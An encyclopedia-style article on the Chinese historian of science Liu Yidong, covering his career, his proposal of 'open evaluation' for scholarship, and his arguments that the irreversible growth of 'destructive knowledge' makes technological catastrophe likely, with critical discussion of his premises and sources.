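# Liu Yidong, historian of science at the Chinese Academy of Sciences: career, writings and warnings about AI

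## Liu Yidong's training, posts and fields of research

Liu Yidong (刘益东, born 1961) is a Chinese historian of science at the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. Since about 1998 he has studied what he calls major technological risk (科技重大风险), meaning dangers from science and technology large enough to threaten all of humanity. His central idea is "destructive knowledge" (致毁知识), the core principles or techniques that people can use to make weapons or other products that cause ruinous disasters. He introduced it in 1999 and developed it in a 2007 book. In *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Technological Risk and the Crisis of Human Security"), Liu (2020) gave nuclear fission and gene editing as examples, and listed strong artificial intelligence among the fields in which he thought researchers should need a licence. For about as long, he has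 also written about how to judge scholars and their work. He has written on futures studies, education and the popularisation of science as well.

### The Institute and the disciplines around it

The Institute (中国科学院自然科学史研究所) began in 1957 as a small research office, proposed by Zhu Kezhen, a vice-president of the Academy, and became a full institute in 1975. In a profile whose latest news dates from August 2016, the Institute for the History of Natural Sciences (2023) describes itself as the only specialised body in China that covers the history of science and technology across all disciplines. It then had 97 staff posts and three departments, one for ancient Chinese science and technology, one for modern China and one for the West. It also had several research centres, including the Center for Science, Technology and Society, which Liu came to direct.

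Liu's rank there is research professor (研究员), the highest research grade at a Chinese institute and the counterpart of a full professor at a university. The grades below it are assistant and associate. Sun Chengsheng, a historian who worked at the same Institute, has held all three. *孙承晟*, his Chinese CV on the site of Tsinghua University's history of science department, lists him as an assistant researcher from 2005, an associate from 2010 and a 研究员 from 2018. The department's English version, *SUN Chengsheng*, translates the last rank as "Professor". Liu is also a doctoral supervisor (博士生导师), which means he may take on PhD students. Chinese academics list this separately because it does not come automatically with the rank.

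Liu's work has been labelled both "science, technology and society" (科技与社会) and "dialectics of nature" (自然辩证法). The first term means roughly what it does in English, the study of how research and its products affect politics, the economy and culture and are affected by them. In China it also overlaps with advice on science policy. The second term comes from the title of an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels. Chinese universities long used it for a broad field of Marxist origin that included the philosophy of science, research methods and the social study of technology. The discipline now appears in the official list of degree subjects as philosophy of science and technology, but the old name survives in courses and journal titles. Liu published three papers in one of those journals, 自然辩证法研究 (*Studies in Dialectics of Nature*), two on the dangers of scientific knowledge (2000 and 2002)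 and one on assessing scholars (2004).

The Institute's work partly explains why Liu, a historian of science, writes about catastrophe. By its own account, the Institute was moving from ancient Chinese science towards the modern period, and it encouraged applied work on philosophy, society and strategy. It also funded Liu's 2020 article under a project on the social risks of technology.

Liu has a further reason, drawn from what the history of science shows about scientists' motives. His 2020 article discusses Simone Weil's remark, quoted by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, that science advances for the sake of technical applications, as a kind of chess match, or as a road to God. Liu thinks the chess match is the best description. He argues that scientists, in the past and today, usually put being first ahead of finding the truth when the two conflict. If he is right, ordinary professional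 ambition will produce dangerous research even without bad or careless people.

He also thinks that nobody else was doing the job. He writes that science and technology have been central to social life for more than a century, yet the disciplines that study them remain marginal within their parent fields, as history of science is within history and sociology of science within sociology. The public listens instead to economists, who in his view know little about technological risk. His complaint about neglect has some outside support, at least for China. In *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (2024), the SOAS China Institute had not yet identified a Chinese research body covering all the risks that could end humanity or civilisation, though it named institutions working on particular areas, such as disease control and nuclear energy.

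In 2026 Hu Zhiqiang and Zhang Baichun, a former director of the Institute, organised a forum on the state of the history of science as a discipline. The editorial note before Zhang's contribution, *科学技术史学科在中国的碎片化趋势* (2026), is in favour of exchange with other fields but against making the history of science a catch-all. Its criticism is that the field has fragmented over thirty years, with more attention to social context and less to science. By that standard, much of Liu's output falls outside the discipline. The 2020 article is a policy argument that uses historical cases and contains no archival research.

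### Posts and stated fields

Chinese journals print a short note on each author, and these notes are the best dated evidence for Liu's career. A note from August 2020 lists him as a research professor and doctoral supervisor working in four fields: history of science and technology; strategy for science and technology; science, technology and society; and philosophy of science and technology. The note in *高端科普智库建设的重要意义* ("The Importance of Building High-Level Think Tanks for Science Popularisation"; Liu, 2021), a short essay submitted in January 2021, omits philosophy, adds talent evaluation and futures studies, and lists strategy first and history third.

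Two notes published five months apart in different journals are weak evidence that Liu's interests changed. Authors adjust such lists to their readers, and the first note accompanied a long paper in an engineering studies journal, while the second accompanied a contribution to a round table on science popularisation. Liu had also worked on evaluation for more than twenty years by then, so the additions weren't new interests.

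The fullest statement of his posts is in the note to Liu (2021), *開放評價、前沿學習與開放教育革命* ("Open Evaluation, Frontier Learning and the Open Education Revolution"), a paper in a Macau journal. It lists him as research professor, doctoral supervisor, director of the Center for Science, Technology and Society, and vice-president of the China Society for Futures Studies (中国未来研究会).

The public record does not show where Liu studied, what degrees he holds, when he joined the Institute or took up these posts, or whether he has retired. A 2024 article still lists the Institute as his affiliation.

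### Open evaluation

Liu says he began his research on evaluating scholars, like his research on catastrophic risk, in about 1998. He criticizes peer review because specialists judge each other's work, and those with the most standing have the most to lose from a result that overturns their own. He concludes that truly original work waits longest for recognition. He also criticizes bibliometrics, the counting of papers and citations, which he thinks rewards people who are good at publishing in prestigious journals and following international fashion. One of his examples is a *U.S. News* ranking for 2021 that placed Qufu Normal University first in China for mathematics, ahead of Peking University, and nineteenth in the world.

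His alternative is "open evaluation" (开放评价), which he first published in 2004 and has revised several times. In the Macau paper, Liu divides it into three stages.

1. **Display.** Scholars present their result publicly, usually online, in a fixed format. For a breakthrough they must state what accepted view or practice it overturns, which problem they posed and solved to get there, what the result is, and what new field it opens.
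2. **Confirmation.** A mixed panel examines the claim. Specialists in the field look only for errors that would sink it. Experts in evaluation check that it is new and grade it. Others assess matters such as environmental effects and risk.
3. **Recommendation.** A result that is new and free of fatal error passes by presumption, whether or not the specialists like it, and the panel's work then serves as a recommendation to users.

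The important change is that specialists have to find a mistake in a paper to reject it. Under peer review, they can do so because it seems unimportant or wrong-headed. In support, Liu cites the economist Justin Yifu Lin (林毅夫), who held that economists should provisionally accept a theory if its logic is sound and no known facts contradict its implications.

In *开放式评价与学术市场* (2018) ("Open Evaluation and the Academic Market"), Liu argued that once scholars display their breakthroughs in a standard form, educated outsiders can judge them too. This would create a real market in scholarship, in which leading researchers could set up on their own and control their own money and staff. In *从同行承认到规范推荐* (2020) ("From Peer Recognition to Standard Recommendation"), he proposed that standard recommendation should replace peer recognition as the hard currency of academic life. He argues that if the recommendation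 procedure is public and another panel can repeat it with the same outcome, users need not defer to the specialists. By his account, the industrial revolution created economic markets and freed people with commercial talent. An "open science revolution" would do the same for people with scholarly talent, and the countries that start it first would attract the best of them.

The Macau paper applies the idea to teaching. Liu says that most students never meet a first-rate teacher, and that second-rate teachers leave them with habits of thought they cannot later break. He calls this the "second-rate education trap". New findings also take years to reach the classroom because specialists must first agree on them. Open evaluation would confirm those findings sooner, identify the researchers behind them, and let those researchers teach large numbers of students online.

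Liu's diagnosis of peer review is familiar, and his proposal to limit referees to finding errors is interesting. But specialists often disagree about whether a contested theory contains a fatal error, and Liu offers no rule for a panel that splits. He also reports no trial in which open evaluation picked out good work earlier than peer review did. The Macau paper rests on argument and examples. Liu's favoured sign of a first-rate scholar is a single breakthrough after ten years of patient work (十年磨一剑, "ten years to sharpen one sword"). This standard would also suit a researcher in his own position, with one long-running idea that he considers undervalued.

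Liu's work on evaluation is also in tension with his work on risk, because he wants disruptive results to gain acceptance faster but wants society to slow or stop some kinds of research. The panel includes people who assess risk, but the rule for passing covers only novelty and the absence of fatal error, so it is unclear what happens to a brilliant result that the risk assessors consider dangerous.

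Liu treats the two subjects as parts of one programme. In the 2020 risk article, he cites his paper on standard recommendation when he argues that changing how scholars are judged is the key to the rise of the social and interdisciplinary sciences, which he thinks humanity needs for its safety. He also repeats a claim from his work on talent, that first-rate and second-rate minds differ in kind. He says the gap is between finding a solution and finding none, rather than between marks of 95 and 70. He cites Max Planck's observation that a new truth wins because its opponents eventually die, but says catastrophic risk leaves no time to wait for that.

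### Futures studies and the popularisation of science

Liu writes about the future with the same urgency. His 2019 article in the journal 未来与发展 (*Future and Development*) is titled "Virtual Science and the Big IT Revolution: Supporting the Rapid Rise of Futures Studies". "Big IT", a term he had used since at least 2015, is his name for all of this century's information technology, from networks and cloud computing to artificial intelligence and virtual reality. In the title, he presents these tools and virtual science as the means of bringing futures studies out of obscurity.

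Several ideas that Liu credits to that article return in his writing on risk. One is a "third view of the future", which holds that humanity can survive if it changes course and puts cooperation before competition and safety before wealth. Liu contrasts this with the optimist's expectation that present trends will continue and the pessimist's expectation of doom. Another is the shift from a society that learns by experience and error to one that learns by rehearsal and error. This idea suits the study of catastrophe, since nobody can learn by experience from a disaster that leaves no survivors. Liu also warns of a "competition trap", in which rivals watch each other so closely that they overlook the harm in the way they are competing. His example is nuclear war, in which the winner may do itself more damage than the enemy could have done.

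In the 2021 essay on think tanks, Liu argues that the public should have a large part in keeping watch over science. He picks out two turning points. In the 1990s the Human Genome Project set aside 3 to 5 per cent of its budget for ethical, legal and social questions, and in 2016 Xi Jinping declared that popularising science matters as much as innovation. Liu takes Xi's statement literally and offers six reasons for it. The most distinctive is that there is now too much knowledge, so choosing among findings and discarding outdated ones has become more urgent than producing more. He calls this discarding "knowledge renewal" (知识更新) and complains that there are many theories of innovation but hardly any of renewal.

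He proposes a national think tank for science popularisation, made up of a network of small studios around individual experts. He says Chinese think tanks put too much effort into winning written comments from leaders and too little into presenting ideas to the public. He also thinks original ideas come from individuals and rarely from large team projects. His essay is one of a set of short statements for a round table, and he does not say who would choose the experts or pay for the studios. He had already made renewal part of his risk programme in the 2020 article, where he lists it among the remedies for a society that still believes research should have no forbidden zones. He wants renewal to stand beside innovation as a foundation of the knowledge society.

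## The concept of destructive knowledge, 1998 to 2007

In his 2020 article, Liu doesn't say what led him to start studying major technological risk in about 1998. The earliest of his own works that he cites there is a 1999 chapter, 科学的目的是追求真理吗 ("Is the Aim of Science the Pursuit of Truth?"), and he dates the concept of destructive knowledge to the same year. The two subjects are connected by his view that scientists put being first ahead of finding the truth. A researcher who only wanted to understand something could keep a dangerous result private, but in a race for priority a rival will soon publish whatever she holds back.

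The main texts of the next eight years broaden the reform he wanted. He cites his 2000 article in *Studies in Dialectics of Nature*, 人类面临的最大挑战与科学转型 ("The Greatest Challenge Facing Humanity and the Transformation of Science"), for both the definition and a first remedy. He argues that science works in two dimensions, phenomena and analysis, and needs a third, value, so that ethical judgement becomes part of research instead of an outside check on it. 试论科学技术知识增长的失控 ("On the Runaway Growth of Scientific and Technological Knowledge"), published in the same journal in 2002, gives his reasons for thinking that the growth is out of control.

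His 2007 book is 智业革命 (roughly "The Knowledge-Industry Revolution"). Its subtitle describes a transformation of science, industry and society forced by the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge. He cites the book for the claim that work on humanity's long-term safety must pay well enough to attract talented people, who would then form their own interest group.

Others shared Liu's worry. In a magazine article, *成也科技败也科技* (2015) ("Made by Technology, Undone by Technology"), he traces it back to Rousseau and says that the atomic bomb turned it into general alarm. After 2000, he says, leading scientists and engineers joined the critics. One of his examples is the computer scientist Bill Joy, who published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in 2000. Joy thought genetics, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they need no scarce materials, and he wanted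 researchers to give up some lines of inquiry altogether. His position is very close to Liu's, who had introduced his own concept a year before Joy's essay.

### What counts as destructive knowledge

Liu's definition covers only the core principles and techniques behind ruinous weapons and products. His examples in the 2020 article are fission, chain reactions, recombinant DNA (joining genetic material from different sources) and gene editing. Gene editing is probably a later addition, since the tools that made it cheap and easy date from the 2010s.

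Liu sorts knowledge by how much damage its military or malicious use could do, not by whether it is good or bad. Fission therefore counts as destructive knowledge, although it also made nuclear power possible. He thinks this works better than the usual remark that technology is a double-edged sword, which lets optimists talk about the benefits and pessimists about the harms.

The Chinese term, 致毁知识, literally means knowledge that brings about ruin, and the English keywords of Liu Yidong's article include "ruin-causing knowledge". *风险本质与发展转型* ("The Nature of Risks and the Transformation of Development"), by the philosopher Liu Xiaoting (2020) in the same issue, has "destructive knowledge" in its English keywords. This is more natural English but slightly too broad, since a recipe for gunpowder is destructive knowledge in the ordinary sense but hardly in Liu Yidong's.

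The limits of the class are less clear. The atomic bomb depended on James Chadwick's discovery of the neutron in 1932, which opened the way to fission. The word "core" presumably excludes this discovery from destructive knowledge, but the 2020 article gives no test for what is core. Liu refers readers to the 2007 book, where he distinguishes narrow and broad senses of the term and "hard" and "soft" kinds of destructive knowledge. The boundary matters because he goes on to ask society to stop this class of knowledge from growing, which regulators can't do unless they can tell what belongs to it.

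### The argument from four premises

Liu sets out four premises in the 2020 article, and parts of them go back to the 2002 text.

1. The benefits of frontier technology cannot offset its harms. The time people save by searching the internet and the time they waste on it can cancel out. But no amount of nuclear medicine makes up for a nuclear war, and no number of gene therapies makes up for an engineered plague.
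2. The growth of knowledge is irreversible. States can destroy their nuclear weapons, but they can't destroy the knowledge of how to make them.
3. Knowledge tends to find application. Liu calls this a chain effect (连锁效应) and describes research and development as its institutional form. The pressure is greatest where the knowledge is most destructive, because a country that leaves a powerful weapon to its rivals risks defeat or blackmail.
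4. Research feeds its own growth and never finishes. It creates needs as well as meeting them, and curiosity, competition and capital drive it on until it has exhausted every possibility. Liu quotes J. Robert Oppenheimer, who held that scientists find the deep things in science because it is possible to find them, not because they are useful.

Liu uses the chain effect to reject the common compromise of accepting limits on technology but not on science. He argues that if discoveries reliably turn into applications, anyone who accepts forbidden zones in technology has to accept them in science too.

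Liu's basic question is whether society can stop the growth and spread of destructive knowledge while scientific knowledge in general keeps growing, and so choose which knowledge to produce. He answers that it cannot, at least under the model of development now dominant in rich countries, which ties science closely to the market. In 2020 he says he has 26 reasons for this, citing the 2002 text, but does not list them. He argues that the danger therefore accumulates. Past a certain point a ruinous disaster is bound to happen, and it becomes more likely all the time unless people intervene.

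Liu considers disaster certain only under the present model, so he isn't a fatalist. He argues for a different model, and that certainty is his reason for urgency. The condition also makes his list of 26 reasons harder to assess. If the reasons are separate obstacles, reformers have to remove every one that is sufficient by itself, but if most are versions of one thing, such as competition between firms and states, a single large reform might deal with many at once.

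The claim about offsetting is the easiest premise to attack. Liu compares catastrophes with ordinary goods such as electricity and medical treatment, which do look small against an event that kills everyone. But some knowledge protects people from catastrophe. *Technological wild cards existential risk and changing humanity*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, starts from a worry like Liu's, that humanity's own progress may now be the source of its greatest risks. It also predicts that new science will provide powerful solutions to many of the greatest challenges. If research lets people deflect an asteroid or stop a natural pandemic, its benefit is survival, the same thing Liu fears destructive knowledge will end. Somebody then has to estimate whether research prevents more catastrophic risk than it creates, and the answer could be yes or no.

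The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) concludes in *Existential risk and rapid technological change* that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with the benefits but no longer are. Liu would welcome this conclusion, but it depends on weighing risks against benefits, which under Liu's premise does not work for frontier technology.

The chain effect has exceptions too. Nine states have nuclear weapons, though many more could build them, and South Africa built a small arsenal and then dismantled it. These exceptions weaken Liu's case less, since he claims only a tendency, and a few users of the worst weapons would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

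### The dilemma of forbidden research

Liu thinks a government that decides to ban dangerous research in advance will act either too early or too late. He calls this the dilemma of forbidden research (科研禁区困境).

Liu's argument about banning destructive knowledge rests on what he calls the short-bridge principle from cognitive science, according to which people can reach new knowledge only from old knowledge that lies close to it. Long before a dangerous discovery, a ban would still work, but nobody can show what it should cover because the neighbouring knowledge does not exist yet. Once that knowledge exists, experts can identify the danger, but by then so many connected lines of work lead towards the discovery that a ban no longer works. Governments could also hardly get a wide ban accepted, even though it would be effective, while a narrow ban is easy to introduce but lets researchers reach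 the same result by a neighbouring route.

Liu presents this as an extension of the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology's effects are hard to predict while it is still easy to change, and that it is hard to change once those effects are clear. He applies the dilemma earlier, to research instead of finished technologies, and also asks how wide a ban should be.

The history of fission fits his account quite well, though he doesn't use it for this purpose. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and had his patent on the idea kept secret. But he didn't know which element would sustain one, so he could not have said which experiments to stop. He learned which element it was after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and he asked colleagues to withhold their results. Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway in the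 spring of 1939.

From 1940, however, physicists in the United States did hold back important findings, including a measurement showing that graphite could work in a reactor. German physicists, who had wrongly ruled out graphite, continued to depend on scarce heavy water. Secrecy did not stop the bomb from being built, but it may have helped keep it from Germany when that mattered most. Liu's dilemma leaves little room for the possibility that a late and incomplete restriction could still delay a dangerous technology by a few years.

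### Whether people can lose dangerous knowledge

The best-known challenge to the irreversibility premise predates Liu's concept. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi published *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* in 1995, drawing on interviews with weapons designers. They argue that designing a bomb takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill and judgement that people learn by working beside experienced colleagues and can't fully write down. For example, designers have to judge how far to trust a computer model that never quite matches a real explosion. If states stopped designing and testing, and the last designers retired without training successors, the skill would fade. A later generation would then have to reinvent nuclear weapons to some extent, because written records would not be enough.

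Part of their evidence is how long other countries took to build an atomic bomb. The Soviet Union had detailed information about the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, yet it didn't test one until 1949. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain didn't test a bomb until 1952. A lack of skill explains only part of the delay, since both countries also had to find uranium and build an industry to process it.

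This weakens Liu's premise but doesn't overturn it. The principle of fission is in every physics textbook and will stay there, and people who know that a bomb is possible start with a large advantage over those who had to find out. But Liu's definition includes core techniques as well as principles, and "irreversible" is too strong for techniques because they can be lost. People can forget how to do something while still knowing that it can be done, and others could notice and react during the years it would take to relearn it.

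Liu came close to conceding this in the 2015 article. He observed that anyone could download the genetic sequence of smallpox or the 1918 influenza virus, but that to an ordinary person it was still only letters on a screen. He feared that DNA synthesisers would improve until they could turn such a file into a virus. By 2020 he could point to a Swiss team that had reconstructed the virus behind Covid-19 in the laboratory. The team were specialists, so their success doesn't show that amateurs could do it. Still, Liu's argument is stronger for biology than for nuclear weapons, because better machines can replace some of the skill and the work needs no rare material that inspectors could track.

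### From accumulating danger to certain disaster

Liu's last step is to conclude that, because knowledge only accumulates, a disaster must come. Simple arithmetic shows what that step requires. Let *p* be the chance of a ruinous disaster in a given year, provided none has happened before. The chance of avoiding one over several years is then the product of each year's (1 − *p*). The figures below are illustrative, and are neither Liu's nor estimates of real-world risk.

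| Yearly risk | Chance of disaster within 100 years | Chance if the pattern continues forever |
|---|---|---|
| 1% at first, growing by a fiftieth each year | about 96% | certain |
| 1% every year | about 63% | certain |
| 1% in year one, 1/2% in year two, 1/3% in year three, and so on | about 5% | certain, but only about 13% after a million years |
| 1% at first, halving each year | about 2% | about 2% |

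Disaster is certain in the long run only if the yearly risks add up to an infinite total, as they do when the risk is constant or growing. A risk that halves every year has a finite total, and most of the danger lies in the first few years. The third row shows why the word "inevitable" can mislead, since a disaster can be mathematically certain and still not matter to any plan people could make.

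Liu's argument requires a yearly risk that stays high or falls only slowly, but his premises don't establish one. He assumes that the stock of destructive knowledge never shrinks. Risk also depends on how many weapons exist, who controls them and how good the defences are, and these can improve while knowledge grows. The world had around 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s, and Liu Xiaoting cites a count of 20,630 for 2012. The number fell even though the knowledge of how to make them remained. Liu Yidong's account of competition between firms and states gives some reason to expect the risk to stay high, but that is a political and economic claim that needs its own evidence.

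Some Chinese scholars distrust numbers in this field altogether. In *科技重大风险研究的范式问题与价值探究* (roughly "Paradigm Problems and Values in Research on Major Technological Risk"), Xu Xu, Qiao Yan and Chen Fan (2025) criticise two attempts to quantify such risks. The first, in the early 1980s, treated a risk as the probability of an unwelcome event, and the second, early this century, treated it as a statistical expected value. They think both neglected the ethical side. This is a fair criticism of estimates of real dangers, but it doesn't apply to using arithmetic to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

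### A later Western parallel, and a Chinese supporter

Western writers later arrived at similar concerns. *Facing disaster* (2018), a survey of the century's greatest dangers, groups them into three main classes. One is the spread of unprecedented destructive power across society through dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful uses. The closest parallel to Liu's whole argument is *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back.

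Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible acts, no authority can solve the worst problems of global cooperation, and motives vary so widely that some people would use any weapon.

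Liu and Bostrom share the irreversibility premise and the conditional form of the conclusion, but they disagree about fission. Liu treats it as a standard case of destructive knowledge, while Bostrom does not count it as a black ball because bombs turned out to need materials that are very hard to produce. He asks readers to imagine a world in which anyone could have made one from common ingredients. Bostrom's version has the advantage of including ease of use in its idea of a vulnerable world. Liu's definition mentions only the scale of the damage, although he often brings up access when he discusses particular weapons.

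Bostrom is also more cautious, since he treats the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, while Liu asserts his conclusion. Bostrom puts the blame mainly on gaps in policing and global governance, and Liu on an economy and a scientific profession that reward whoever is first. Liu published the main parts of his argument well over a decade earlier, and his 2020 article discusses Bostrom's work on existential risk without citing this paper.

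In that article, 21 years after he introduced the concept, Liu Yidong does not respond to any named critic of it, Chinese or foreign. Liu Xiaoting, a supporter, accepts that the irreversible growth of destructive knowledge makes it impossible to rule out major technological risk, and he wants risk studies to replace the double-edged sword metaphor with Liu Yidong's model. But he also writes that nuclear weapons have made another war on the scale of the Second World War much less likely, and that the nuclear powers work together to limit the weapons' spread despite their disputes. This implies that fear of a destructive technology can make people behave better. Liu Yidong, by contrast, attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to luck.

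## Why Liu thinks existing safeguards fail, and what he proposes, 2014 to 2020

If destructive knowledge keeps accumulating, people depend on laws, codes of ethics, deterrence and the good sense of scientists to prevent its use. From 2014 Liu wrote mostly about why he thinks these safeguards fail. He began with the economy, in a 2014 article on "extensive innovation" (粗放式创新). He adapted the phrase from Chinese economists, who call growth extensive when it comes from using more land, labour and resources rather than using them better.

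In his 2015 magazine article, Liu defined extensive innovation as innovation that pursues mainly economic returns and neglects public morals, its own dangers and its harm to outsiders. His example was a Chinese township enterprise that makes paper, keeps the profits and pollutes its neighbours' river. He called the United States a township enterprise too, because it innovates quickly and lets the whole world share the risk.

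Liu thinks firms have little choice but to keep bringing out new products. A chip lasts seven or eight years, and manufacturers would go bankrupt if customers waited for their old ones to wear out. Research is the only kind of innovation that supplies new products steadily. Public worry does not slow this down much. Liu notes that the genetically modified crop industry grew a hundredfold in little more than a decade, during a fierce dispute about its safety.

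He also wrote that all present innovation is "extensive", which is too sweeping. Drug companies spend years on safety trials before they can sell a new drug. If their work counts as extensive, the term no longer separates careless from careful innovation.

### Ten gaps in human safety

In 2016 Liu wrote about society's inability to correct large errors, in 2017 about the need for deadlines, in 2018 about the failure of research ethics and in 2019 about deterrence. He combined these points into a longer argument in an article that he revised as Covid-19 spread and published in the *Journal of Engineering Studies* in August 2020. The article lists ten gaps in humanity's defences.

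1. Ethics, law and safety regulation cannot bind every laboratory.
2. Responsible, moral researchers can still produce dangerous results.
3. Mutual deterrence does not keep anyone safe once weapons are cheap.
4. People cannot keep the benefits of a technology and avoid its harms.
5. Less skilled people cannot detect dangers that more skilled people create, as drug testers in sport find with new forms of doping.
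6. Society notices gaps too late to close them, a wider form of the dilemma of forbidden research.
7. Society cannot choose which knowledge to produce, the conclusion Liu draws from his four premises.
8. The Western model of development rewards speed over safety.
9. Society cannot correct its largest errors.
10. Research on major technological risk is weak.

Liu concedes that some of these overlap and that he has left others out.

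### Rules and responsible scientists

Liu says rules work in everyday life because the few people who break them do limited harm. In science, he argues, others can copy a single success, so one laboratory working outside the rules is enough to make them fail. He counts 233 countries and regions with differing laws, and also points to the high seas, desert islands, hackers and amateurs. His example is a baby born in 2016 with DNA from three people. The United States did not allow the technique, so an American team used it in Mexico.

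Liu's article leaves out a Chinese case that would have served him better. In 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Zhongxuan Liu, Jingyi Xu and Jiayou Shi (2024), in *He Jiankui's unprecedented offense and worrying comeback*, trace the scandal to deficient institutions in China and say it prompted legal reform. In March 2022 the Communist Party and the State Council issued national guidance on the ethics of science, as the editors of *Studies in Dialectics of Nature* (2022) reported. The case supports Liu's view that the rules are weak, because nobody stopped He before the twins were born. It also shows that a state can strengthen its rules within a few years, though only inside its own borders. Almost no country regulates biological threats adequately, according to the Blog of the APA's *The Increasing Global Biosecurity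 Threat* (2025).

Liu argues that making scientists more responsible, which many writers on technology hope for alongside better rules, would not rule out a disaster. A small irresponsible minority could still cause one, and so could responsible people. Otto Hahn, who discovered nuclear fission, broke no ethical rule. Albert Einstein urged the United States to study the bomb because he feared that Germany would build one first. The Manhattan Project was responsible innovation by the standards of the time, but Liu says that from the standpoint of humanity it was as irresponsible as innovation can be. He is wrong only to treat Hahn's Nobel Prize as proof of responsible conduct, since the prize rewards discoveries. The Hahn case is his best argument against relying on personal ethics, because a more conscientious chemist would have had no reason to stop.

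### Deterrence and large errors

Liu thinks governments have stretched the logic of nuclear deterrence to cover newer weapons. He objects that biological weapons need no scarce materials and that far more countries could make them than could make nuclear weapons. Companies, amateurs and terrorists can use research services open to anyone, and laboratories lose samples through leaks and theft, so governments no longer control who can destroy whom. Deterrence can't prevent accidents, and an engineered virus could spread back to the country that released it.

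Others share Liu's worry. The American microbiologists Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, warn that biological weapons could copy themselves and be made easily with common expertise. Wang Xiaoli (2020), in *生物安全：全球战略稳定的新兴变量* ("Biosecurity: An Emerging Variable in Global Strategic Stability"), argues that new biological weapons and the erosion of arms control already unsettle relations between states. But Wang seeks a solution within the framework of strategic stability, which Liu wants to abandon.

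Past attacks give some reason to doubt that these weapons are easy to use. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, yet its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s killed nobody. Fear of retaliation had nothing to do with that failure, so it doesn't undermine Liu's point about deterrence. His claim that the threshold is low was more of a forecast.

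He considers the failure to correct large errors the most serious gap. Liu adds three dilemmas of his own to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each act in their own interest both end up worse off. In the "moving train" dilemma, society cannot stop to repair a mistake, so it carries on while it argues. In the "double-edged sword" dilemma, he repeats his premise that benefits cannot offset catastrophic harm. In the "magic ring" dilemma, technology gives ordinary people the power to make enormous mistakes, and some will give in to temptation.

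Liu says people can correct a large error only if they agree on what is wrong, expect everyone to gain from fixing it, can act together effectively, and have the other necessary conditions in place at the same time. He thinks people agree on what is wrong with the environment but don't expect everyone to gain from fixing it, and he cites the American refusal to sign the Kyoto Protocol. (The United States did sign it, but never ratified it.) On technological risk, he thinks people don't even agree on what is wrong.

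The example of the ozone layer weakens Liu's claim that the mechanism for correcting errors has failed. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it, every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the layer is recovering. This fits Liu's conditions quite well, because manufacturers could profit from selling substitutes. It gives little reason for optimism about weapons, where one side's gain is often the other's loss.

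### The figures and their sources

Liu opens the 2020 article by citing a 2008 thesis that used an international database of emergencies. It puts the number of technological disasters between 1900 and 2006 at about 6,152, with 92 per cent of them in the last 30 years. That is roughly 190 a year in the last three decades and six a year in the 77 years before. The earlier figure is hard to believe, because American coal mines alone had several hundred accidents with five or more deaths in those 77 years, though not all of them would meet the database's usual threshold of ten. Researchers set up the database only in 1988 and had to fill in the earlier decades from whatever records they could find.

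The argument would fail even with better records. Most entries in such a database are transport accidents, fires and explosions. Liu insists that major technological risks differ in kind from ordinary ones, so by his own reasoning, counting these accidents cannot show that an engineered plague is becoming more likely.

Liu says that leaks from American biological laboratories rose from 16 in 2004 to 128 in 2008 and 269 in 2010, and attributes the figures to a 2012 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). These were reports of thefts, losses and releases, and a "release" could be a needle prick or a spill inside the laboratory. From 2004 to 2010, the CDC received 727 reports and identified 11 infections, with no deaths and no spread to other people. Congress first required such reports in 2002, so laboratories were still learning what to report.

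By Liu's figures, the number of high-security laboratories at most tripled between 2004 and 2014. Even if it had tripled by 2010, reports per laboratory would have risen more than fivefold in six years. Laboratories are unlikely to have become five times as careless, so better reporting probably explains most of the rise, though these figures are not enough to calculate its exact share. A narrower definition gives a much lower count. *What kinds of biosafety risks are associated with biotechnology research?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites David Manheim and Gregory Lewis, who documented 71 exposures or infections with highly infectious agents between 1975 and 2016. Their number is surely too low, since many accidents never become public.

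The growth in laboratories is better evidence for Liu's argument than the growth in reports. Zhou and Peng (2020), of the Academy's Institute of Zoology, want China to strengthen its high-security laboratories, but accept that each one is itself a serious hazard and that having more is not always better.

Liu's worst source is Larry Romanoff, whom he cites for claims that the United States has long studied pathogens aimed at particular races and once ran about 130 biological weapons research facilities. Romanoff's article appeared on Global Research, a Canadian website known for conspiracy theories, which in March 2020 also published his claim that the coronavirus came from the United States. Liu should not have relied on the article for accusations this serious. He didn't need it, because he also observes that the Biological Weapons Convention permits defensive research, which can produce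 dangerous knowledge whatever its purpose. For American programmes, he could have cited Ding Chenjun, Chen Fang and Zhang Zhiqiang (2020), whose *美国生物安全战略与计划体系及其启示与建议* ("The Biosecurity Strategy and Planning Framework of the United States") had surveyed national strategies, laws and major projects two months earlier.

Liu has a stronger case when he objects that American officials approved experiments altering bird flu viruses in 2018. He leaves out the government's long review of such research, which began in October 2014 and for which the ethicist Selgelid (2016) wrote a white paper. That review was a safeguard, and officials still approved the work. Liu would call this a failure, though a supporter of the experiments would consider it careful judgement.

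### Beck, responsible innovation and existential risk

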